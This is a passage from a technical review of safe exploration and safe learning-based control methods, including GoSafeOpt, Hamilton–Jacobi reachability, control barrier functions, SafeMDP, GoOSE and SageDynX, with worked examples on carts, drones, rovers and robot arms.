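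The method also needed a safe starting policy, so the agent first trained on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area, then switched to a smaller goal. The experiment used three robots, with five random seeds for each. After the switch, LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit. An augmented Lagrangian method, which penalises violations much as other Lagrangian methods do, quickly exceeded the limit with all three robots because it had to learn a new penalty. It eventually earned slightly more reward than LB-SGD, whose caution limited exploration.

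CPO exceeded the cost limit in every task, even after 10 million steps of training for two of the robots and 100 million for the third. The LAMBDA runs took about 2 million steps for the first two robots and 4 million for the third.

LB-SGD's safety proof does not cover these experiments. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBDA's model introduces errors that the proof's assumptions exclude. The proof also assumes a safe starting policy, so it does not bound the number of collisions while the agent was learning the easier task.

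### When the unknown constraints are linear

If the operator knows that the constraints are linear, they can use readings near the seed to estimate the constraints much further away. Frank–Wolfe methods use these estimates to take longer steps. They find the point within the estimated constraints that is best under a linear approximation of the objective, then move part of the way towards it. Finding that point is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even with many parameters.

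According to Usmanova and colleagues, a method of this kind from 2019 needs on the order of d³/ε³ measurements for convex costs. A 2020 method by Fereydounian and colleagues needs about d²/ε⁴ and also covers non-convex costs. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, both formulas give a million measurements, compared with 100 million for LB-SGD on a convex problem. But the comparison favours the Frank–Wolfe methods, because they assume the operator can measure the gradient of the cost directly. They also lose their safety guarantee if the constraints are curved.

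### Local search that permits violations

Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, combine a GP with local steps. Their method, LCBO, chooses trials near the current setting to reduce uncertainty about the gradients, then takes a step that lowers

Q(x) = f(x) + (ρ/2)·‖c(x)‖²,

where f is the cost and c(x) measures how far the constraints are violated. Unlike the logarithmic barrier, this penalty is zero until a violation occurs. If the cost falls by 1 per unit of movement and the violation grows by 1, Q is lowest at a violation of 1/ρ. In the theorem, ρ equals k^(1/4) at step k, so the violation at that point would still be about 0.18 after 1,000 steps.

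LCBO is not a safe method. Jing and colleagues explicitly allow trials that violate the constraints and use them to improve the model. Every run also begins with as many random trials as there are parameters, with no check that they are safe.

LCBO looks useful when violations do no harm. Jing and colleagues tested it on synthetic problems with 25, 50 and 100 parameters, two structural design problems and a simulated running robot with 102 parameters, with 1,000 evaluations per run. On the synthetic problems, it found better feasible settings than constrained expected improvement and three other methods. On the robot, HdSafeBO did about as well between 500 and 800 evaluations, but LCBO gave more consistent results. On one of the structural design problems, LCBO took longer than some of the other methods to find any feasible setting. Jing and colleagues left out LineBO because it needs a feasible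 start and a connected feasible region, and they did not test LB-SGD.

LCBO's proven rate is also polynomial in the number of parameters, but much slower than LB-SGD's. With d parameters and n noisy readings, its bound on a squared error shrinks like d^(7/6)/n^(1/6). Halving the bound on the error itself therefore takes about 4,000 times as many readings, compared with 128 times for LB-SGD in the non-convex case. The two theorems make different assumptions, and LCBO's good results within 1,000 evaluations suggest that its bound is very loose.

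### Choosing a method

An operator should first hold constant any parameters that have little effect and split the rest into groups that hardly interact. The choice of method then depends mainly on how many parameters remain and how many trials the machine can withstand. The boundaries in the table are rough, because no study has compared all these methods on the same machine.

| Parameters | Trials and noise | Method | Main sacrifice |
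|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Tens of trials, moderate noise | SafeOpt or StageOpt on a grid | None beyond their usual assumptions |
| 3 to 6 | Tens to a few hundred trials, moderate noise | SafeOpt with a swarm | Proof of reaching the best certifiable setting |
| 6 to 20 | A few hundred trials at most, moderate noise | SafeCtrlBO | Efficiency, if many parameters interact strongly |
| 10 to 40 | Hundreds to thousands of trials, optimum probably inside the boundary | LineBO | Reliable progress along the boundary |
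| 10 or more | Many quick trials with very little noise, or gradients available | LB-SGD | Search beyond the nearest local optimum |
| Hundreds or more | Some violations tolerable, and a reliable mapping to a smaller space | HdSafeBO | A promise of no violations |
| 25 to 100 | About 1,000 trials, violations harmless | LCBO | Safety during the search |

An operator whose machine returns only values should calculate (2dσ/ν)² before choosing LB-SGD. This is roughly the number of pairs of readings needed per step to reduce the gradient error to 1. If it is in the hundreds, a GP method is the better choice, even if it explores only part of the space.

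## Backup controllers and safety filters from control theory

A search that certifies settings outward from a seed can't cross an unsafe gap, however many parameters it can handle. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) includes a one-parameter example. The system has a single state s, which starts at 0, and the controller should keep it as close to 0 as possible. A trial is unsafe if s ever exceeds 0.9. The setting x can lie anywhere from −6 to 5, and each step changes the state to

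1.01·√|s| − 0.2·√|x·s|,

plus a little noise. Without the noise, s settles at (1.01 − 0.2√|x|)².

| Setting x | Where the state settles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.27 | Safe, and the best setting |
| −3 | 0.44 | Safe |
| 0 | 1.02 | Unsafe |
| 3 | 0.44 | Safe |
| 5 | 0.32 | Safe, and the best positive setting |

Settings between about −0.1 and 0.1 are unsafe. If SafeOpt starts at 3, it can certify settings up to 5 and down to nearly 0.1, but never −6, because any slope limit that let it certify a setting on the other side of the unsafe range would also let it certify every setting inside that range.

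The two safe regions are far apart in x, but the system passes through similar states in both. The state climbs from 0 to 0.44 with x = 3 and from 0 to 0.27 with x = −6. Someone watching the state during a trial at −6 will therefore see only states from which switching back to 3 is safe. In a trial at 0.05, the state would pass 0.44 and head for 0.93, but switching to 3 on the way would bring it back down.

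### Switching to a backup during the trial

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm, which GoSafeOpt extends to systems with more state variables. GoSafeOpt alternates between a local and a global stage. The local stage is an ordinary SafeOpt search that also records every measured state and the setting in use at the time. Since the rest of that trial was safe, the same setting will be safe from the same state again, however the system gets there.

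In the global stage, the algorithm tries the uncertified setting with the widest bounds on the constraint. The trial continues as long as the record contains a state s_b, reached with a backup setting x_b, for which

l(x_b) − h ≥ L·(‖s − s_b‖ + Ξ).

The left side is the backup's safety margin, calculated from its lower confidence bound. On the right, s is the current state, and L limits how much the backup's worst safety value can change with the state it starts from. Ξ is the farthest the state can move between measurements. If no record passes the test, the algorithm switches at once to the backup with the most margin left at s.

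The test includes Ξ because the algorithm can react only when it takes a measurement. The state moves by at most Ξ between measurements, so a backup that passed the test at the last measurement is still safe.

In the earlier drone example, gain 2.0 had a safety margin of 16 cm. If position is the drone's whole state and L is 1, then at 1 m/s and 50 measurements per second, Ξ is 2 cm, so a trial of another gain can continue while the drone is within 14 cm of a recorded position. With ten measurements per second, Ξ is 10 cm and the permitted distance falls to 6 cm. With five, Ξ is 20 cm, which exceeds the margin, so no uncertified trial can begin.

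If the trial ends without a switch to a backup, the algorithm adds the tested setting to the safe set and starts a new local search there. If it had to switch, it puts the setting aside. That setting may still be safe, so the algorithm checks it again when it has recorded more backups.

The original GoSafe instead models safety as a function of both the setting and the starting state. An extra stage starts trials from different states to map where each backup works, and GoSafe switches to a backup when a trial reaches the edge of that map. The map requires a grid over the states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Sukhija and colleagues therefore consider GoSafe impractical beyond about three state variables.

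### What the guarantee covers

If its assumptions hold, GoSafeOpt keeps every trial safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including the trials it interrupts. It needs everything SafeOpt needs, plus regular state measurements and valid values for L and Ξ. If the measurements are noisy, the algorithm must add an allowance for the noise to Ξ.

The safety requirement must also depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest clearance, rather than on a total over the trial. If a motor may produce only a certain amount of heat per trial, for example, an uncertified setting might use 60% of that allowance before the switch and the backup another 70%. Together they would exceed the limit, although each would be acceptable alone.

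The measured state must contain everything that affects the system's future behaviour, which rules out some systems that black-box tuning can handle. For example, many industrial controllers keep a running total of past errors. The same position and speed can then lead to different outcomes, so a backup that worked the first time may fail the second. GoSafeOpt permits such controllers only if the operator includes the running total in the state.

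The guarantee of finding the best safe setting also requires that the search can certify outward to that setting from another one whose entire trial stays close to recorded states. If every controller in the best region swings a robot arm through a part of the room that no safe trial has visited, GoSafeOpt will interrupt all of those trials and never find the region. The theorem guarantees only that the number of trials is finite, and in the worst case the algorithm has to try every uncertified setting on the grid.

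### Tests on a pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two controller gains. GoSafe used 20 trials for a SafeOpt search and 100 to map starting states before it tried any uncertified gains. In most of the uncertified trials, the pendulum's state came too close to the edge of the mapped region, and the backup controller took over. The algorithm eventually found a second safe region with slightly better performance than the first, and the pole never fell in any run.

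Constrained expected improvement found similarly good gains in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The experimenters gave it a length scale ten times longer, which made it explore faster. On this pendulum, avoiding all failures took over a hundred additional trials for a small improvement on SafeOpt's result. Those extra trials are worthwhile only if a failure is much worse than a trial.

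The experiment also departed from the theory by using a fixed switching threshold and by entering zero for both performance and safety into the GP whenever the backup took over. Those zeros can distort the model, as can a −1 entered for a crash.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, which had to follow a path near a wall. They tuned the arm's stiffness in three directions, with each value between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's. The algorithm received the state 250 times a second and checked the switching condition 100 times a second. In three runs of 50 trials each, neither GoSafeOpt nor the swarm version of SafeOpt violated the constraint, and GoSafeOpt found a better controller. Its best stiffness was at the upper limit in two of the directions, so a wider range might have given a better result.

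Nobody knows whether the arm's safe settings form separate regions. GoSafeOpt may have done better because it could jump to a distant part of the same region without first certifying the settings in between. In a simulated arm task with two parameters, however, a grid search revealed a separate safe region. GoSafeOpt found it and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid, while SafeOpt barely improved on its seed. About 0.1% of GoSafeOpt's trials (roughly four in 4,000) were unsafe, all during the local stage.

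In these tests, Sukhija and colleagues relied less on theory and more on prior knowledge than the algorithm's description suggests. They fixed the confidence bounds at 3 or 4 standard deviations and used distance thresholds instead of the formula containing L. They found suitable ranges for these values in a simulator before running the real arm. GoSafeOpt needs no model of the dynamics while it runs, but it would be much harder to set up without a simulator.

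How often the search switches between local and global stages also affects its progress. On the one-parameter example, it progressed faster with five local trials between global stages than with ten. With one local trial and ten global ones, it got stuck at a poor setting because it had too few backups.

### Braking before the wall

GoSafeOpt can classify a state as recoverable only if a safe trial has passed near it. An operator with a model of the system can calculate which states are recoverable before the system reaches them.

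Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 2) = 1 m. If p is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the recoverable states are those with

p ≥ v²/4.

From any of these states, full braking keeps the cart within the set. Control engineers call such a set controlled invariant. A learning algorithm can drive the cart in any way inside the set, as long as something else applies the brakes at the boundary. At 2 m/s, the boundary is 1 m from the wall, so a controller that waits until the sensor shows danger at 0.5 m will crash even with full braking.

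Like GoSafeOpt's switching test, the braking rule must account for what could happen before the next measurement. If the controller can act only every 0.1 s, a cart coasting at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m between actions, so it must start braking at 1.2 m. If the learner might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that interval, the distance rises to about 1.42 m.

The calculation also depends on the brakes. If they provide only 1.5 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 1 m hits the wall at 1 m/s. One line of algebra gives the safe set for a cart with known brakes, but robots with several interacting motions and partly unknown dynamics need other methods.

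### Reachable sets with a learned disturbance

In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown disturbance d(s). They measure d(s) at each moment as the difference between the observed motion and the model's prediction. A GP fitted to these measurements gives a range D(s) for the disturbance in every state, such as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations.

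Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from game theory and control, then treats the disturbance as an opponent. It computes V(s), the smallest clearance that will ever occur if the controller acts optimally and the disturbance is as harmful as D(s) permits. The learner may take any action while V(s) > 0. When V(s) reaches 0, a safety controller takes over and applies the best action against the worst disturbance.

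Suppose the disturbance can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s². Braking then slows the cart by at least 1.5 m/s², so V = p − v²/3 and the safety controller must act at 1.33 m from the wall. If later data reduce the limit on the disturbance to 0.1 m/s², this distance falls to 1.05 m and the learner can use more of the track.

A range D(s) that is too narrow makes the safe set too large. Akametalu and colleagues therefore check the range during operation. For a single disturbance with a range centred on m, and extending r to either side, their measure of reliability is

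λ = 1 − |d − m|/r.

λ is 1 at the centre of the range, 0 at the edge and negative outside. When λ falls to 0.1 or below, the algorithm raises the safety controller's threshold from 0 to the current value of V. If the cart's range is ±0.5 m/s², a measurement of 0.46 m/s² gives a λ of 0.08. If V is then 0.4 m, the safety controller acts from then on whenever V falls to 0.4 m. The system stays safe if the range is correct along the boundary of at least one level set between the old threshold and the new one, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

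They tested the check on a real quadrotor moving up and down in a room. In one experiment, the range for the disturbance was ten times narrower than in their previous flights and did not contain the true disturbance. Without the check, the drone left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, the drone detected the problem immediately, retreated to the state with the highest V and computed a new safe set from the data. The theorem did not apply because the range was wrong everywhere, so retreating was only the best available response.

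Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) developed the method further in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing. When they switched on a fan that the model did not include, the check kept the quadrotor out of the affected region. In a flight without the check, it hit the ground.

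A safety controller can also disrupt learning, because a learner that does not account for V may keep driving towards the boundary, where the safety controller repeatedly overrides it. Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty of −γ·ln(V − V_L) to the learner's cost, where V_L is the level at which the safety controller acts and γ sets the penalty's weight. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole on a one-metre track, the penalty reduced both the number of interventions and the time taken to learn the task.

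The main obstacle is computation, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The quadrotor tests used only three: height, vertical speed and rotor speed. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), recomputing the full safe set during operation is infeasible for most realistic systems. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, save time by enclosing the reachable states in boxes, which are quick to compute but may contain states that the system cannot reach. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys other methods, which learn V by reinforcement learning. A learned V is an approximation, so the set where it is positive may include unsafe states.

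### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

For a balancing robot, the operator may care less about walls than about whether the controller can still recover. The states from which it will return the system to its target, without leaving the set on the way, form a region of attraction. A Lyapunov function W(s) can certify such a region. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum at rest. If

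W(next state) < W(s)

for every state other than the target with W(s) ≤ c, then all states with W(s) ≤ c belong to the region of attraction. The system moves "downhill" at every step and so can't leave.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this test to partly unknown dynamics. They combine a known model with a GP for its errors and require W to fall even in the worst case that the GP's bounds allow. They check this on a grid of states, with an extra margin for the states between grid points.

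For example, let s be the signed distance from the target and W = s². Suppose the model predicts that each step multiplies s by 0.8, and the GP limits the model's error to 0.1s². In the worst case, the next state is 0.8|s| + 0.1s² from the target, which is less than |s| only when |s| < 2. If more data halve the error limit, the certified region grows to |s| < 4.

Exploratory actions have a weaker condition to meet, since they may move the system away from the target as long as the worst-case next state stays inside the certified region, where the current policy can bring it back. At s = 1, the learner could try an action that might move the system to 1.5 but not one that might move it to 2.5. The learner chooses the state and action whose outcome is most uncertain, updates the GP, and then looks for a better policy and a larger region. If the new policy has a smaller region, the learner can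 return to the old one.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated pendulum. Their model assumed too low a mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy could recover from only a small range of angles. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy had a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. They used β = 2, which gives a probability for each state separately, not for the whole region. Checking a grid of states would also be impractical for systems with many state variables.

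Convergence to the target does not by itself prevent collisions, because a cart might swing past the wall before coming to rest at the target. The operator therefore has to choose c small enough that the certified region contains no forbidden states.

### Filters that change individual actions

A safety filter checks each action the learner proposes before the system executes it. If the action would keep the system in an invariant safe set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a similar action that is safe. Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters are two common designs.

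A control barrier function b(s) is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside. The filter chooses the action u closest to the learner's proposal for which

db/dt ≥ −α·b(s).

The constant α > 0 sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. Far inside the set, b may fall quickly, but at the boundary b is zero and may not fall at all.

For the cart, b can be the spare stopping distance, p − v²/4. If a is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

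a ≤ 2(α·b/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to wall | Spare distance b | Action permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | Accelerate at up to 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | Coast or brake |
| 2 m | 1 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 2 m/s² |

This filter starts to slow the cart well before the last possible moment. A larger α would delay the braking and leave the learner more freedom. Finding b is the hard part. A formula that ignores speed, such as b = p, would not work because b would reach zero only at the wall, too late for the cart to stop.

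A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. At every step, it searches for a plan that begins with the learner's action, keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the cart, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stopped short of the wall. If such a plan exists, the filter permits the action. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible or continues with the last plan that worked.

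The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. Braking from 2 m/s takes one second, or ten steps of 0.1 s. A filter that plans only five steps ahead can't plan a stop from more than 1 m/s, so it would limit the cart to about that speed even in the middle of an empty track.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) uses a GP to model uncertain dynamics in this kind of planning. It computes confidence bounds around the whole predicted trajectory and requires them to satisfy the constraints. A terminal set ensures that a safe action will still exist at the next step. Uncertainty can accumulate along the trajectory, so a longer plan may be harder to certify even though it gives the system more time to stop.

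With any of these filters on the machine, a black-box search can try settings beyond an unsafe gap. However, each score then measures the setting and the filter together. An unsafe setting may score well because the filter keeps correcting it, but it would crash the machine if the filter were later removed. The operator should therefore record how often the filter intervened in each trial.

### The price of a model

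The methods differ in what they require beyond the settings and scores of a black-box search.

| Method | The learner keeps control while | Additional knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| GoSafeOpt | A recorded backup has enough margin | State measurements and limits on how fast the state and the outcome can change |
| Reachability | V(s) is above the intervention level | A partial model and a range for the disturbance |
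| Lyapunov function | The worst-case next state has W ≤ c | A partial model, a bound on its errors and a suitable W |
| Control barrier function | Its action satisfies the limit on db/dt | A model and a suitable b |
| Predictive filter | A safe plan to the terminal set exists | A model, a terminal set and time to plan at every step |

As Fisac and colleagues point out, a model's guarantees hold only if the model is valid, and allowing for its errors leaves the learner less room to explore. If the cart's brakes might provide as little as 1 m/s², the filter must allow 2 m for stopping from 2 m/s, twice the distance needed at 2 m/s². On a short track, the learner could then never reach that speed. If the operator assumes 2 m/s² and the brakes are weaker, the filter will brake too late every time, because the same error affects every decision.

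Checking the model during operation helps only if the data can reveal the error in time. Coasting or accelerating provides no evidence about a cart's brakes, so the first evidence might come too late, at the boundary of the safe set. The operator could instead test the brakes at 0.5 m/s, far from the wall. Brakes of 2 m/s² would stop the cart in about 6 cm and brakes of 1.5 m/s² in about 8 cm, so the position sensor must be accurate enough to detect a 2 cm difference.

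## Exploring safely when actions change the state

Nobody can return a Mars rover to its landing site between trials, so each trial starts where the last one ended. The black-box constraint g(x) ≥ h applies to each setting separately, so it allows a state that is safe in itself but leads only to unsafe ones.

### Reachability and returnability

Safe exploration of a Markov decision process (MDP) therefore adds two requirements, both of which must be met using certified states only. A state is reachable if the agent can get to it from the seed, and returnable if the agent can get from it back to the seed. Kim and colleagues count a state that fails either requirement as unsafe, whatever its safety value. Papers in this field often call the two requirements together ergodicity.

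Suppose a rover can visit four places arranged in a ring. It can drive both ways between neighbours, except that the slope from the rim to the valley floor is too steep to climb back up. The safety threshold is 0.

| State | Possible moves | Lower bound on g | Certified | Returnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landing site (seed) | To 2 and 4 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Rim | To 1 and 3 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
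| 3. Valley floor | To 4 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 4. Sand field | To 1 and 3 | −0.5 | No | Not yet |

The algorithm finds the returnable states by starting with the seed, adding every certified state that has a move into the set, and repeating until nothing changes. It adds the rim because the rover can drive from there to the landing site. The valley floor comfortably passes the safety threshold, but its only exit is the sand field, where the rover might get stuck. The algorithm therefore leaves the valley floor out of the set, and the rover must not enter it.

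If later readings raise the lower bound at the sand field to 0.2, states 3 and 4 become returnable, because the rover can then leave the valley through the sand.

Returnability is stricter than the controlled invariance used in control theory. A rover that could stay parked on the valley floor forever would satisfy invariance, because it would never enter an unsafe state, but it could not explore anywhere else.

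SafeOpt does not need to test whether it can reach a certified setting or return from it. An experimenter tuning a drone, for example, can switch directly from any pair of controller gains to any other.

### Carrying SafeOpt's safe set into MDPs

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel restricted an agent to policies that could return to known safe states with high probability, but did not prove how much of the safe region the agent would explore. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause proved this in 2016 for SafeMDP, which combines the requirement to be able to return with SafeOpt. In SafeMDP, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

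SafeMDP uses lower confidence bounds and a Lipschitz constant to certify states as safe, as SafeOpt does, but keeps only those the agent can also reach and return from. The agent then goes to the most uncertain state in this set where a measurement might certify a new state. When the danger comes from a move, such as crossing a steep slope between two points, the method applies the constraint to moves instead of states.

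SafeMDP explores the whole safe region without regard to any goal. In 2018, Wachi, Sui, Yue and Ono added a reward. Their algorithm, which later work calls SEO, looks for a policy that earns nearly the best reward while staying safe. But it does not deliberately gather information about the constraint, so it may get stuck as Safe-UCB did, never certifying the states that lead to the best region.

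### GoOSE

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause separated the search for good decisions from the search for safe ones. Their algorithm, GoOSE, takes proposals from an oracle, which can be any optimiser or planner that ignores safety, and investigates only those not yet certified as safe.

The algorithm maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that it has certified as safe, reachable and returnable. The optimistic set contains those that might still qualify if the constraint is as favourable as the upper bounds allow. To build the optimistic set, GoOSE replaces the lower bound in the Lipschitz rule with the upper bound minus a tolerance ε:

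u(z) − ε − L·|x − z| ≥ h for some z in the set.

Each round has the following steps.

1. The oracle proposes a decision x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out and the oracle receives the result.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE lists the states whose own safety is still uncertain and ranks them by how cheaply a path could lead from them to x*.
4. It finds the highest-ranked state that a reading somewhere in the pessimistic set might certify. Among the places where such a reading is possible, the agent measures the most uncertain one.
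5. GoOSE updates both sets. It returns to step 2 if x* is still in the optimistic set and to step 1 if not.

Suppose a planner wants the rover to visit the valley floor. That state is already certified, so GoOSE checks whether it can certify the sand field, which blocks the way back. The sand field is 3.5 units from the landing site, and the slope limit is 1 per unit. If the bounds at the landing site are [3.0, 4.2], the lower bound guarantees only that the sand field's value is at least −0.5. But if the landing site's true value is near 4.2, precise readings there could guarantee a value of up to 0.7 at the sand field, so the rover takes more readings. Bounds of [3.7, 3.9] would certify the sand field with a margin of 0.2, and the rover could go down into the valley. With bounds of [3.1, 3.3], no reading at the landing site could certify the sand field, and the planner would have to choose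 another destination.

GoOSE also automates a comparison that SafeOpt left to its operator. In the earlier example of a stalled search, SafeOpt might retest setting 1 just to certify setting 0, whose value is at most 2.1. With GP-UCB as the oracle, GoOSE would next try setting 3, whose upper bound is 2.4. It would try to certify setting 0 only if further readings brought that bound below 2.1.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that GoOSE stays safe with high probability and that the number of safety measurements it takes has a bound similar to SafeOpt's. Apart from those measurements, the oracle behaves as if it had been given the safe set at the start. If the oracle's regret per trial shrinks towards zero in an ordinary problem, it does so here too. In the worst case, the oracle's proposals force GoOSE to explore everything, making it no more efficient than SafeMDP.

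### GoOSE in both settings

For Bayesian optimisation, Turchetta and colleagues used GP-UCB as the oracle and compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 of two. GoOSE's average regret fell faster, especially with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer boundary and the other methods used more trials exploring it. GoOSE did better partly because regret counts every trial, while SafeOpt and StageOpt are designed only to find a good final setting. The same function was also both objective and constraint, so GoOSE's safety measurements provided information about performance too.

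The MDP experiments simulated a rover on real Martian terrain. The Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the experiments set the limit at 25°. With grid points 10 m apart, this allows a height difference of about 4.7 m between neighbours. The experiments used maps of 16 places, each 100 to 150 squares on a side, with four start-goal pairs per map. The table gives the results as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

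| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed to find a first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route driven while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest samples, but its route cost was about 18 times SEO's. For a rover with worn wheels, the route may matter more than the number of slope readings, but SEO can't guarantee finding a path even if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest shortening GoOSE's route by giving distant states a lower priority. In 800 artificial grid worlds, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP.

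These tests hardly examine returnability. The Mars constraint used the absolute steepness of a slope, so each move was equally safe in both directions, and the same was true in the artificial worlds. Any safe route out was therefore a safe route back, and a situation like the valley floor could not arise.

The rover also began with considerable knowledge, because the experimenters fitted the GP's length scale and variance to 1,000 noisy readings from random places on each map. They say such readings could come from satellite images. They also set β to 3 instead of the theorem's value, and used the GP's own bounds instead of the Lipschitz constant.

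### Planning when the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the agent knows where each action leads. A drone in gusty air has the opposite problem, because its operator knows where the walls are but not exactly how the drone will respond to a command. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, study systems of the form

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k) + noise,

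where s_k is the state at step k, u_k is the action and F is unknown. One GP for each state variable gives a band for F, and every function inside the bands is a plausible model.

The plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every plausible model (pessimism about safety). It must also pass, under at least one plausible model, through a state and action where F is still uncertain (optimism about information).

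Suppose a cart's motor provides between 1 and 2 m/s² at full power, its brakes provide at least 1 m/s², and nobody knows how it behaves at 2 m/s. The plan is to accelerate at full power for one second and then brake. With the strongest motor and the weakest brakes, the cart travels 1 m while accelerating and 2 m while braking, so the plan is safe if 3 m of track are free. The operator learns how the cart behaves at 2 m/s if the motor is strong enough to reach that speed, but if the cart reaches only 1 m/s, the operator still learns how strong the motor is.

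The proof turns this argument into a threshold. To guarantee at least one measurement where the uncertainty is e or more, the planner must aim for a place where it is at least

e + L_w·(1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1))·(e + n), with q = L + L_w.

H is the number of steps in the plan, n is the largest possible noise, L limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two states, and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes with the state. With L = 1.1, L_w = 0.1, e = 0.01 and no noise, the threshold is 0.036 for 10 steps and about 45 for 50 steps. Keeping it at 0.036 for 50 steps would require e to be about 0.000008. This would make the limit on the number of plans more than a million times higher, because that limit grows at least in proportion to 1/e². Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when L is above 1. Noise also limits the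 accuracy they can guarantee.

### What the guarantee requires

The operator must supply an RKHS norm bound for each component of F, a limit on the noise, and an initial safe set. A known controller has to keep the system inside this set under every plausible model, and the system must be able to get from any state in the set to any other within a fixed time.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then, the planner can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a margin ε and connected to the initial policies through other safe policies. As in SafeOpt, it cannot reach safe policies that are separated from the initial ones by unsafe policies.

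Learning the dynamics everywhere would waste time if only a few manoeuvres earn reward. The group's main algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can guarantee under all of them. If the difference is small enough, the algorithm stops exploring. Otherwise, it collects data that help to reduce it, preferably near the most promising trajectory. The algorithm always keeps a certified way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it, and nobody has to reset the system between trials. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy, Prajapat and colleagues also assume that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known accurately. Their performance bound covers only rewards over a finite horizon.

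They also proved a lower bound on the number of samples any such method needs, and describe SageDynX as matching it up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel. Those factors can be large. With d state variables and accuracy ε, the upper bound for SageDynX grows like (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2d) and the lower bound like (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(d/2). For six variables and ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 2.2 million and 1,200 samples, ignoring constants.

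The experiments simulated a drone with six state variables following a heart-shaped path, and a racing car with four state variables. Over 10 random seeds for each task, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives. One never learned from new data, and the other explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before it began to optimise. The second was almost bound to have high regret while exploring, so the result mainly supports exploring and optimising together, as GoOSE does. Each control calculation for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

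### Checking safety on sampled models

A computer can't check a plan against infinitely many plausible models, so the SageDynX experiments used a finite sample of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large such a sample must be. Its safety requirement is looser, because it limits only the expected total cost of each episode to at most ξ, and the actual cost of an episode may exceed ξ.

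The SBSRL algorithm draws M random dynamics functions from the GP prior and, as data arrive, clips them to the GP's confidence band. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be at most ξ minus a safety margin in every sampled model, and the uncertainty along its path must reach a set threshold. Because of the second condition, the agent explores only when the most rewarding policy would provide too little information. Exploration ends when no safe policy reaches the uncertainty threshold.

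The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here d is the number of state variables and B bounds the RKHS norm of the prior model's error. If p is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean GP stays within ζ of zero everywhere, φ(ζ) is −ln p. The margin subtracted from ξ is

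ζ·√d·T²·c_max/σₙ,

where T is the number of steps per episode, c_max is the highest cost per step and σₙ is the noise standard deviation. This margin must be smaller than the unused part of the cost limit under a policy known to be safe at the start.

For example, ζ must be below 0.00014 with two state variables, B = 1, 50 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and an unused cost allowance of 5. Even if the sampled model had to match the true one at only one state and action, δ = 0.01 would require about a billion samples, and matching it everywhere requires far more.

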